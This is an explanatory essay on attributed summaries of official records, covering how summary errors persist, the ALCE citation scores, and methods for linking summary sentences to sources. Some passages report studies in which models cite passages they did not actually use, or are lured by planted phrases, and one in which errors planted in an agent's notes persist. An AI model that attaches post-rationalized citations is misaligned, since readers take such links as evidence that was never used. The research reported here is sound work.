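Suppose a committee record states that a repair "may cost up to £4 million", and a clerk files a summary stating that it "will cost £4 million". A month later, an officer uses the summary to write a budget paper and refers to "the £4 million repair". The budget paper matches the summary, so comparing the two reveals no error. A reader would have to check the original record to discover that "may" and "up to" were dropped.

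Hopkins, who has worked in British policing, investigations and related fields for more than 17 years, argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that few people return to the source text and that the next reviewer tends to start from the filed summary. A polished draft also looks as if someone has already thought it through, so a busy reviewer checks whether it reads well and may not notice that it has merged two people's accounts.

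Corrections can hide the model's errors from the organization. If an officer corrects a cost in a summary without recording the change, the file looks as if the model got it right. Managers who see a hundred files without errors can't tell whether the tool is reliable or staff have been correcting its work. They may decide that its summaries need less checking.

Hopkins argues from professional experience and gives no measurements of how often this happens. The examples in the piece, the Post Office Horizon scandal in Britain and the Robodebt scheme in Australia, show officials relying on a computer system's output before anyone had properly questioned it. But Horizon was accounting software and Robodebt calculated welfare debts. Neither involved generative AI, so they are evidence about officials' trust in computer output more generally.

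People find it especially hard to challenge errors in files about them. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), which tested AI models on recordings for policing, found that even among models that ranked well, 13.6% to 29.5% of the events they reported were unsupported. These models also attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Unless someone is responsible for catching such errors, a police record could attribute one person's threats to another. To contest the record, the person wrongly named would first have to know that a machine had produced the claim, and then get access to the footage.

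There is some direct evidence that errors persist, but it comes from software. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the stored notes of an AI agent that used those notes to answer questions about a long dialogue with images. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted facts were still in the notes, and the agent had quoted the faulty note in 97% of the resulting wrong answers. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the notes were the only evidence, and by 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. The test used one model and 20 scenes, so it can't show how often human officials repeat an error from a file.

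## What attribution means and what it proves

An officer who has only the filed summary can't tell that the record said "up to £4 million" where the summary says £4 million. If that sentence of the summary linked to S1, the officer could check the record's wording. How much such a link proves depends on what counts as support. The link is more useful when the reader has less text to search for that support.

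### "According to the record"

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define support with an everyday test. A system produces a sentence s and points to P, one or more parts of its source. The sentence is attributable to P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to this statement:

According to P, s.

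"According to S4, the committee deferred the vote to 12 May" passes the attribution test. "According to S5, residents favour the repair" should fail because S5 covers only 40 people. Like faithfulness, attribution does not depend on whether the claim is true.

The result of the test depends partly on what the person applying it knows. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. It supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, but only for a listener who can add and who knows that these three films make up the trilogy. The "chosen level of confidence" also allows some judges to be stricter than others, for example about rounded figures.

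A sentence also needs a clear meaning before anyone can compare it with a source. "He was 25 years old" is unclear by itself because it doesn't identify the person. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is incomplete, since it was true for only one year of his life. Earlier sentences can supply the missing details, so the definition of attribution applies to a paraphrase that includes them, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

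In a summary of the committee record, "Reyes would back it if the county paid half" is clear if the previous sentence is about the bridge repair. If it were the opening sentence, readers couldn't tell what "it" meant, so the sentence would fail whatever the record contained.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge these two conditions in order. The annotators first read the summary without the source and decided whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the summary. Hiding the source at first made them stricter, because people who have the document open tend to use it to fill gaps in the summary.

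The instructions for judging support were also strict, requiring more than entailment alone. Annotators had to reject a summary that changed even a slight detail, used misleading wording or left out important context. They could also consider whether the source's author would accept the summary as accurate.

### How much text a link covers

A link can lead to a whole document, a passage of fixed length, a sentence or a few chosen words. For the claim that Reyes's support depends on the county, the link could open the complete minutes, the page on the bridge, S3, or just "if the county paid half".

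*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much text a reader would have to check with each option. It uses summaries of several news articles in which people had marked the supporting words. The reading times in this table assume 250 words a minute and six characters a word, including the space.

| The link leads to | To check one fact | To check one summary sentence |
|---|---|---|
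| Whole documents | 4,680 characters (3 minutes) | 7,227 characters (5 minutes) |
| Sentences | 279 characters (11 seconds) | 485 characters (19 seconds) |
| Chosen words | 128 characters (5 seconds) | 231 characters (9 seconds) |

News articles are short, so readers here need only minutes to check a link to a whole document. A link to a 200-page transcript would save them no time. Passages of fixed length are a compromise. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) divided their sources into 100-word passages, which take about 24 seconds each to read, partly because people can verify these more easily than the whole web pages that some commercial systems cited.

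Most systems link whole summary sentences to the source, but a sentence often contains several facts, and the reader may doubt only one. The texts that Hirsch and colleagues tested averaged 2.6 facts per sentence. They therefore propose a task called a localized attribution query, or LAQuer, in which the reader highlights any words in the summary and the system returns the source words that support them.

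More exactly, let o be the summary and o₁ to oₙ its highlighted parts. The system must return source spans s₁ to sₘ that together entail the meaning of the highlighted words in the context of o. The spans should contain only what is needed for that. If the reader highlights "would back it", the system must first work out that "it" is the bridge repair, then find words in the record that show both Reyes's position and what it concerns.

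It is hard to pick out only a few words from a source and still fully support a summary. In one test on news summaries, a language model that selected supporting words cut the text a reader had to check from about 1,680 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But the share of facts with full support fell from 84.5% to 49.7% by an automatic measure, and from 91.5% to 39.0% in a small sample that the researchers judged themselves. The selected words often supported a detail without identifying the wider subject. In one case, they supported a list of issues at a confirmation hearing but not the fact that the nomination was for the Supreme Court.

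The committee record has the same problem. S3 refers to what Reyes would support only as "it", so a link to S3 alone doesn't establish what that is. Adding S2 to the link solves this and takes a few more seconds to read. The shortest link isn't always the quickest to use, because a reader who can't interpret it has to search the document.

### Scoring a set of links

Gao and colleagues also devised the usual scores for cited text, as part of a benchmark called ALCE. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Both use a function φ, which is 1 if a passage entails a sentence and 0 otherwise. In practice, an entailment classifier computes φ.

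Let s be a sentence, C all the passages it cites joined together, and c one of those passages.

- **Recall:** s scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
- **Irrelevance:** c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, c can't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without c.
- **Precision:** c scores 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

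The final scores are averages, over sentences for recall and over citations for precision. Here they are for a summary of the committee record:

| | Summary sentence | Citations | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Officer Lind said the cost of the bridge repair may reach £4 million. | S1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| B | Councillor Okafor opposed it this year, and Councillor Reyes would back it if the county paid half. | S2, S3 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
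| C | The committee deferred the vote to 12 May. | S4, S5 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| D | Residents favour the repair. | S5 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Sentence A is a paraphrase of S1, which supports it alone.

Sentence B needs both its citations. S2 has nothing about Reyes's position and S3 has nothing about Okafor, so neither supports all of B alone. Neither is irrelevant, because removing either one leaves part of B unsupported.

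S4 alone fully supports sentence C, and the survey in S5 has no bearing on the date, so the citation to S5 is irrelevant. It doesn't lower recall, but it wastes the time of a reader who opens it.

Sentence D fails because it overgeneralizes from the survey. Its citation, S5, also scores 0 for precision, because a citation can be precise only if its sentence has a recall of 1. Without that rule, S5 would count as precise. It doesn't meet the definition of irrelevant, because removing it leaves an empty set of passages, which can't entail D.

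Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations are precise, so precision is about 67%.

The precision rule allows some redundancy. If another page of the minutes repeated that the committee had deferred the vote to 12 May, C could cite both pages without penalty, since either page alone would support it. But the rule mishandles partial support. Suppose a closing note in the record restated both councillors' positions, and B cited S2 and that note. S2 would count as irrelevant because the note alone supports the whole sentence, even though S2 supports half of it.

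The automatic scores agreed with annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. People give credit for partial support, which probably explains some of the difference.

A faithful summary can have a low recall score. If C cited only S1, its recall would be 0 even though the record supports every word. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated unsupported claims from citation errors in "deep research" systems, where several language-model agents search the web and write a report with citations. They traced 84.7% of the errors in one system's final reports to the agent that put the report together. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support. The rest were citation errors, such as leaving out a needed source or relying on a note without a source. Their automatic method matched human labels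 on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so these shares are approximate.

When a linked passage doesn't support a sentence in the summary, a reader can't immediately tell whether the sentence is wrong or its support is somewhere else in the source.

### The argument for attribution

The case for adding links to summaries rests on five premises. If all of them hold, a reader can find the important errors in a summary with less work than reading the source.

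| Premise | Main objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Each summary sentence rests on a few passages. | A sentence such as "Nobody raised safety concerns" rests on the whole record. |
| 2. The linked passage entails the sentence. | Models often cite a passage on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. |
| 3. The reader opens the passage and judges it correctly. | Many readers may trust a link without opening it, or miss a lost "may" when they do. |
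| 4. This check catches the errors that matter. | An omission has no sentence in the summary, so it has no link. |
| 5. Checking costs less than reading the source. | When the source is short or the summary reworks it heavily, checking can take as long as reading. |

Most sentences probably rest on a few passages. In Worledge and colleagues' study of cited answers to questions, paraphrases averaged 1.33 citations per cited sentence, and sentences that condensed or combined their quotations averaged 1.90. But the exceptions are important in official records. "Most speakers opposed the plan" depends on every speech, and no single passage can show that nobody mentioned safety.

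The evidence on whether linked passages entail their sentences is much less favourable. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote research reports with citations to web pages. A program fetched each page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

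These rates may be somewhat too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, although it may have belonged only to the last one. The task was also harder than summarizing a document the user supplies. As the limit on uses of search and other tools rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

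Summaries of a single document should do better, and Hirsch and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In two of their deep research systems, the agents that summarized one document made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of the sentences tested. A similar agent that summarized all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%. But an agent with only one document can hardly cite the wrong one. The low rates show that these summaries were mostly faithful, but not that the agents could have linked each sentence to the right page of a long transcript.

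A failed link can still be useful. A reader who follows the link from "Residents favour the repair" to S5 will see a survey of 40 people and may realize that the sentence is too broad. But if a third of the links in a summary fail, the reader has to look elsewhere for support so often that the links soon stop saving time.

The time it takes to check a summary also depends on how the summary presents its material. Worledge and colleagues found that people took over 40% longer to verify paraphrases than direct quotations from the same sources. For the four-sentence summary of the committee record, following all six citations means reading all five sentences of the record, one of them twice, so the links save no time. For the 200-page hearing transcript, however, links cut the reading from four hours to 12 minutes. Even if judging the passages tripled that time, the reader would finish in 36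 minutes.

### Support and use

A passage can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes "correct" citations from "faithful" ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the statement. This sense of "faithful" differs from the one used for summaries because it describes how the model arrived at a sentence.

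Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that contains the answer. The model may take "Berlin" from the document and cite it, or it may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the document because it contains the same answer. The output is identical in both cases, but in the second the citation is post-rationalized. Such a citation can also be wrong, as when the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

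Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. A model that cites the document it used shouldn't cite another because of a few added words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

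Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with no planted words. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. Without planted words, the model cited all of these documents somewhere in the answer, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. With planted words, it cited 79% to 90% of them. A high raw figure for this group, such as the earlier 55%, can therefore reflect the selection rather than the planted words.

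For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was essentially zero, so the planted words accounted for the whole effect. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

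Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the statements in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia rate as roughly one citation in seven, but the three sets combined give 145 out of 1,123, or 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward when a program found the final answer correct. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points, and it gave the models fixed passages although their training had involved searching. Still, the result makes sense, because the reward didn't depend on whether a model cited the right passage.

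The one-in-seven figure is also the share of citations that moved when someone planted a lure, so it doesn't directly estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. A model could take an answer from the Ledger article and then choose the wrong number for its citation. It could also answer from memory and cite the Ledger article both times, which the test would miss. Khan and Bhuyan themselves point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions.

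In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to add a citation. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The decision to cite may therefore be made in parallel with the answer rather than depend on it. The study tested one small model with one document per question and very short answers, so the finding may not hold for long summaries by current systems.

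Someone who only wants to check a sentence arguably doesn't need to know how the model produced it. Whether S4 entails "The committee deferred the vote to 12 May" depends only on those two texts. S4 supports the sentence equally well whether the model started from S4 or guessed the date and then found S4. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between sources that support an output and sources that influenced it. Its test for support uses only the statement and the source, while its test for influence refers to the model. Similarly, an editor verifying a date doesn't ask whether the reporter looked it up before or after writing the sentence.

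One argument for the other side is that when nobody opens a link, its value as evidence depends on how the model chose it. If a model cites a passage only when it has drawn the sentence from that passage, the citation is some evidence of support even unread. A citation chosen by matching names and phrases shows little more than a shared subject. Such matching would fit Onweller and colleagues' results, in which links were usually relevant but much less often sufficient.

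Word matching is also bad at catching the errors that readers most easily miss. "The repair will cost £4 million" shares nearly all its important words with S1. A model that generated the sentence from learned patterns and then looked for a match would choose S1, and a hurried reader would see the right figure and accept the citation. Khan and Bhuyan argue that a careful reader's check fails to catch post-rationalization for this reason, but their example doesn't quite show it, because a reader who asked whether "Heath Ledger plays the" supported the full answer would see that it didn't.

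So whether the model used a passage doesn't matter to a reader who has properly compared it with the sentence that cites it. It does matter for every citation the reader takes on trust, and to people with other questions, such as a developer trying to find out why a summary went wrong. Worledge, Shen and colleagues give the example of a legal document written by a model, where a lawyer may need to know both that it complies with local law and which earlier documents it borrowed from.

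### What no link leads to

Links start from sentences in the summary, so no link leads to a passage that the summary omits. The scores don't detect these omissions either. Despite its name, citation recall measures how much of the summary has support, not how much of the source the summary covers.

Suppose an editor revises the four-sentence summary above. The editor deletes the claim about residents, removes the useless citation to S5 and cuts Okafor from sentence B:

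- Officer Lind said the cost of the bridge repair may reach £4 million. (S1)
- Councillor Reyes would back it if the county paid half. (S1, S3)
- The committee deferred the vote to 12 May. (S4)

Recall rises from 3/4 to 3/3 and precision from 4/6 to 4/4. (S1 counts as precise in the second sentence because it shows what "it" means in S3.) But the summary no longer mentions the only objection to the repair, so a reader could open every link, judge every passage correctly and still not learn that Okafor opposed the work. Gao and colleagues score the content of an answer separately for a related reason. Copying the start of the best-matching passage and citing it earns almost perfect citation scores but leaves out much of what the question asked for.

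A program could use the links to list everything in the source that no summary sentence cites. For this record, the list would contain S2 and S5, and a reader would spot Okafor's objection at once. But the 200-page transcript has about 60,000 words, and 30 links to separate 100-word passages cover only 3,000 of them. Someone would still have to decide which parts of the remaining 57,000 or so words were important.

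Missing context is a related problem, in which the linked passage supports the sentence but another part of the source changes how a reader should take it. Suppose Lind withdrew the £4 million estimate later in the hearing. S1 still fully supports the sentence about the cost, because Lind did give that estimate. If entailment were the only test, checking against the whole transcript wouldn't change the verdict, because in classical logic adding premises never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

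Annotators following Rashkin and colleagues' instructions could catch this error, because they had the full source and had to reject summaries that left out important context. A reader who opens only the linked passage can't apply that rule. Word-for-word quotes can also lose context. Hirsch and colleagues compared extracts that two deep research systems had copied from web pages with the full pages, and found that 3.8% of one system's extracts and 6.4% of the other's had lost context that they needed. To discover that Lind had withdrawn the estimate, a reader would have to look for Lind's later remarks in the hearing transcript, and nothing in the summary or its links would suggest doing so.

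## How attributed summaries are produced

A program can choose the passage behind a summary sentence before, during or after the writing of that sentence. An early choice can shape the wording, while a late one leaves the wording as it was. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | When the program makes the link | Does the wording depend on the link? | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
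| Citing while writing | With each sentence | Only if the citation comes first | One longer run of the model | Missing or wrong citations |
| Selecting passages first | Before writing | Largely | Several runs of the model | A bad selection carries through to the summary |
| Linking afterwards | After writing | No | Many quick comparisons | A plausible passage for a wrong sentence |
| Paraphrasing an extract | Before writing | Yes | A fast extraction and one run of the model | Lost content, and claims that get stronger in the rewrite |
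| Reading the model's attention | After writing | The link is an estimate of what the wording depended on | One extra pass through an open model | Little testing on paraphrases |

### Citing while writing

The simplest method gives every passage of the source an identifier and tells the model to end each summary sentence with the identifier of the passage that supports it. For the committee record, the output might be "The committee put off its vote until 12 May (S4)". The model generates "S4" the same way it generates the rest of the text, so it could also write "S5", which is the wrong passage, or "S9", which doesn't exist. A program can easily catch "S9", but catching "S5" requires a reader or an entailment check.

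The order of sentence and reference matters. Let x be the input, c a summary sentence and r its reference. By the chain rule, the probability that the model writes both is one of these products:

- Sentence first: P(c | x) × P(r | x, c)
- Reference first: P(r | x) × P(c | x, r)

When a model writes a sentence before its reference, the reference has no effect on the sentence's wording. Xia, Wang and colleagues reverse this order in *Ground Every Sentence*. Their model alternates between writing a reference and writing a claim based on it.

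Models without special training often cite unevenly. In tests for *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models answered biomedical questions from five documents and cited only the first two 81.8% of the time. The answers also tended to start with one or two uncited sentences. Some versions of the system let the model retry invalid citations up to three times. On one set of questions, the retries failed around 40% of the time, perhaps because the documents had no wording the model could quote as evidence.

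*C²-Cite* (2026) traces part of the problem to models treating citation numbers as generic placeholders. Its training method ties each number to the content of the passage it refers to. On the ALCE benchmark, this training improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% over the best earlier method.

In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model to cite source sentences as it summarizes. Their program wraps each source sentence in a tag of eight arbitrary characters, such as "a3f5e823", so that the model can't guess a citation from the sentence's position. A stronger commercial model wrote more than 22,000 example summaries with these tags. The team dropped examples with tags that weren't in the source or with citations bunched together.

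Another language model then scored the results. The trained model passed 84% of the checks, compared with 50% for the model it was built from. The largest gains were in following the format (90% against 14%) and covering the main points (60% against 13%). But none of the five kinds of check tested whether a tagged sentence supported the claim next to it. The test therefore shows that a mid-sized model can learn to cite regularly, but does not measure how often its citations are right. The prompt for the training examples required each tag to appear exactly once, which is awkward when one source sentence supports two parts of a summary.

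### How much to cite at once

A system also has to determine how many passages each sentence needs. If it always cites one, it will leave half of "Okafor opposed it this year, and Reyes would back it if the county paid half" without support, but always citing two would add a useless passage to most sentences. One approach is to train a small classifier to predict whether a sentence needs no source, one source or several, using simple features such as length and readability. The system then searches for passages based on that prediction.

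The size of each passage matters too. Short passages are quicker to read, but models seem to find them harder to cite well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, split documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four open models then handled 585 requests, including summaries of long government reports. A judge model scored the citations by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

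F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers compared only statements that cited about the same amount of text, so that larger chunks wouldn't score higher just because they included more of it. The smallest available chunks were not the best in any of the 16 comparisons. Chunks of four or eight sentences scored highest in 12 of them. Among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with chunks of eight.

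Wang and colleagues suggest that citing single sentences leaves out context needed to understand the evidence. In their example, the model cites the sentence that names Alberic III but not the neighbouring sentences that give the relationship in question. S3 in the committee record has the same weakness because it contains an unexplained "it".

Some of the gain probably comes from how precision is scored. It is the share of cited chunks that contain relevant information, so an eight-sentence chunk counts in full even if only one sentence is relevant. A model that cites eight single sentences needs all eight to be relevant to get the same score. Recall doesn't have this problem because the judge looked at all the cited text together. A system could also let the model cite a paragraph and have a second program highlight the sentence most likely to be relevant, which would keep most of the reader's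 time savings.

### Selecting the passages first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, turn the usual order around. Their system chooses the evidence and then writes from it, so the links exist before the summary does. Here is how it might produce the sentence about Reyes:

1. **Select.** The model copies out the parts of the record that belong in the summary. They include "the bridge repair" from S1 and "Councillor Reyes would support it if the county paid half" from S3.
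2. **Plan.** The model sorts these spans into groups, one for each sentence of the summary, and puts the groups in order. The two spans above form one group.
3. **Write.** The model receives the group and the summary so far, and writes the next sentence: "Reyes would back the repair if the county paid half."

The two spans become the sentence's citation. If the model had selected only "Councillor Reyes would support it", the sentence might have been "Reyes would back the repair". That sentence matches its span but leaves out Reyes's condition. A reader who sees only the highlighted words would not notice the omission, so the program should also show the rest of S3.

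Human annotators compared a shortcut version of this approach with a system that cited whole documents while writing. The shortcut version plans and writes in a single run, then smooths the result. Both systems used Google's Gemini.

| Task | Citation | Sentences with full support | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several documents | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries of several documents | Selected spans | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
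| Long answers to questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Long answers to questions | Selected spans | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Checking took about half as long for summaries and 41% less time for answers. For summaries, the cited text shrank from 844 tokens per sentence to 75, about 11 times shorter. The paper describes its citations as 45 times shorter on average, but that figure is for answers. The time saved comes from the shorter citations, so another method that produced equally short ones should save about as much.

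For summaries, the shorter citations supported fewer sentences. Annotators marked 109 sentences as unsupported across the study, but about 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. This is probably because the model sees the highlighted spans inside the full documents and can also use the surrounding text. The annotators didn't assess the version that writes one sentence at a time. On an automatic measure, it had better support than the shortcut for summaries (79.5% against 72.8%) but worse support for answers (78.7% against 89.3%).

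The full procedure uses a lot of computation, since a ten-sentence summary takes 12 runs of the model: one to select, one to plan and ten to write. It also requires precise copying and formatting, which is difficult for small models. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, tried the procedure with Qwen2 7B on two sets of questions, and it failed on 355 questions in one set and 448 in the other, even with up to five retries.

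*TracSum* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a medical benchmark for a similar approach. It has 500 abstracts of melanoma trials, with short summaries of each on seven topics, such as dosage and side effects. The summaries include citations to individual sentences. The paper also presents a system with two parts, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. A "tracker" decides whether each sentence of the abstract is relevant to the topic, and a "summarizer" then writes a summary from the relevant ones.

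Given only those sentences, the summarizer included 67.1% of the facts in the reference summaries. Given the whole abstract as well, it included 79.8%, with little change in the other scores. Chu and colleagues think the abstract helped by explaining abbreviations and technical terms. But adding the abstract also ties the summary less closely to its citations, because the summarizer can use sentences that the tracker rejected.

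The tracker decides separately for each combination of sentence and topic. An abstract averages about ten sentences, so seven topics require about 70 decisions. For a 200-page hearing transcript with 3,000 sentences, the same number of topics would require 21,000. The tracker also processes each sentence alone, so it could easily reject S3 for the bridge repair topic because S3 never mentions a bridge.

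### Linking after the summary is finished

Software can also add links to a finished text, including one that a person wrote. It usually starts by turning every sentence of the summary and the source into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. It then compares each summary sentence with each source sentence, often by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

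Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The program links the summary sentence to the source sentence with the highest score.

The weakness is easy to see with a cruder measure, the share of distinct words in a summary sentence that also appear in a source sentence, ignoring endings such as the "s" in "supports". The first row is the sentence about Reyes from the previous method, and the sentences in the other three rows are wrong.

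| Summary sentence | Closest source sentence | Words in common | Does the source sentence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes would back the repair if the county paid half. | S3 | 7 of 9 (0.78) | Yes, if the reader knows what "it" is |
| Councillor Reyes supports the repair. | S3 | 4 of 5 (0.80) | No, the condition is missing |
| Councillor Reyes opposed the repair this year. | S2 | 6 of 7 (0.86) | No, that was Okafor |
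| The bridge opened in 1931. | S1 | 2 of 5 (0.40) | No |

The program finds a passage for every sentence, because some passage in the record is always the closest match. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the link for 1931, but no threshold can keep the faithful sentence and reject the other two, because both score higher.

Embeddings handle paraphrase better because they place "back" near "support". But cosine similarity, unlike entailment, is the same in both directions. "Lind said the repair may cost up to £4 million" and "Lind said the repair will cost £4 million" get the same score whichever one is the source, so the score can't distinguish a summary that weakens a claim from one that strengthens it.

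An entailment classifier can, in principle, tell whether a passage supports a summary sentence. It should reject S3 as support for "Councillor Reyes supports the repair". But it will also reject a faithful sentence that draws on two passages if it is given them one at a time. It also has to process every pairing of a summary sentence with a transcript sentence, which means 90,000 pairs for a 30-sentence summary of the 3,000-sentence hearing transcript. Embeddings need only one calculation for each of the 3,030 sentences, followed by quick arithmetic.

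*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for analysts, who can't report anything without knowing its source. Three analysts judged links from 30 sentences of human-written news summaries. The embedding links gave better support, but the analysts marked the linked passage as contradicting the summary in 10% of judgements. For the entailment links, the figure was zero when the program offered one passage and 7% when it offered three. Most of these passages merely lacked some of the summary's information or dealt with a related topic, which suggests a poor link rather than an error in the summary. A few described a different period, when the facts had been different.

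Many systems combine a quick search with a slower check. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries and answers in English and Chinese, with sources that included meeting transcripts and government reports. Three search methods together found 77% of the correct source sentences, but only 34% of what they returned was correct. When GPT-4o chose from these candidates, 73% of its choices were correct, but it found only 55% of the correct sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well when choosing from the candidates, but scored 13% on both measures when it worked from the documents directly.

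These models are now old, and GPT-4o had an advantage because it also drafted the labels that people then corrected. More importantly, the test contained no invented sentences, so it measures how well a program finds the source of a sentence that has one, but doesn't show what the program would do with an invented sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1931".

In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues propose deliberately linking incorrect summary sentences to the source, so that readers can locate and correct the error. For "Councillor Reyes supports the repair", S3 is the passage a reader needs to see. The harm comes from presenting the link as proof. A program could show the closest passage with a separate warning that the passage doesn't seem to entail the sentence.

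Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, used four collections to compare citing while writing with adding citations afterwards. Adding citations afterwards covered more of the text, with competitive accuracy and moderate delays. Citing while writing was more precise but slower and less complete. Better coverage is an advantage for an official record, where a missing link leaves the reader to search the whole document, provided that a separate check tests whether the cited text entails the summary's claims.

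### Paraphrasing an extract

A system can first build an extractive summary, made of sentences copied from the source, and then have a language model rewrite it into smoother prose. Because the origin of each copied sentence is known, each new sentence should come from one of a few source sentences, which leaves much less text to search when attributing it.

B and colleagues tested this with an extraction program called occams, which picks sentences that together cover the important content within a length limit. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote the extract as a paragraph and was instructed to add nothing. For comparison, the same model summarized the documents directly. The team used embeddings to find the three closest source sentences for each summary sentence, and annotators judged whether these supported or contradicted it. The table gives the share of judgements in which annotators found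 a contradiction.

| Source and annotators | Paraphrased extract | Direct summary |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Reports on cyber threats, general analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Reports on cyber threats, security experts | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Posts and news about disasters | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The paraphrased extracts also had full support more often on all three kinds of source. For news and cyber threats, at least 74% of judgements were of full support, compared with 58.9% for disasters, where the source text was often broken or cut short. Each percentage is based on about 90 judgements of 30 sentences, so the gap in contradictions for news is 5 versus 12.

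The comparison favoured the paraphrases in one respect, because their links could lead only to the extract. For news, the extract was typically about five sentences long, so the three sentences shown to an annotator were likely to include the right one. But this is also the method's main practical benefit, since a reader has only about five sentences to search.

Rewriting an extract can still introduce errors. In one cyber report, the source called a network compromise "likely" and the paraphrase called it "highly likely". In a news story, a woman had been married to an alleged gunman for almost ten years, but the paraphrase said she had known him for almost ten years. Both paraphrases would link to the correct passage despite misstating it. In meeting minutes, the extract could appear beside the paraphrase so that readers can compare them without opening a link.

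### Reading the links from the model

The attention heads that bring in information from the source might also reveal which passage a word came from. Ding and colleagues turned this into a method for linking any phrase in an output to its source:

1. For each token of the output, take the two source tokens that received the most attention when the model predicted it.
2. Join these sets for all the tokens in the phrase. If e(r) is the set for token r, the evidence for a phrase with tokens r₁ to rₖ is e(r₁) ∪ … ∪ e(rₖ).
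3. Remove isolated source tokens. Models give a lot of attention to punctuation and other tokens that carry no meaning, and these would clutter the result.
4. Add the evidence for grammatically related words, such as the verb and its subject.

The last step deals with a limit of models that read from left to right. Suppose an answer gives a company's earnings as "one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively". When the model writes "one", it hasn't yet written the year, so its attention may not pick out the passage about 2012. The last step uses grammar to link "one" to "2012" afterwards.

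On two collections, the full method with Qwen2 7B found the right passage or sentence for 93.3% and 84.6% of phrases. Without the grammar step, it found 79.4% and 70.9%. GPT-4, given only a prompt to find the evidence, found 90.6% and 62.1%. The method took between 0.05 and 0.43 seconds per phrase on a single graphics card.

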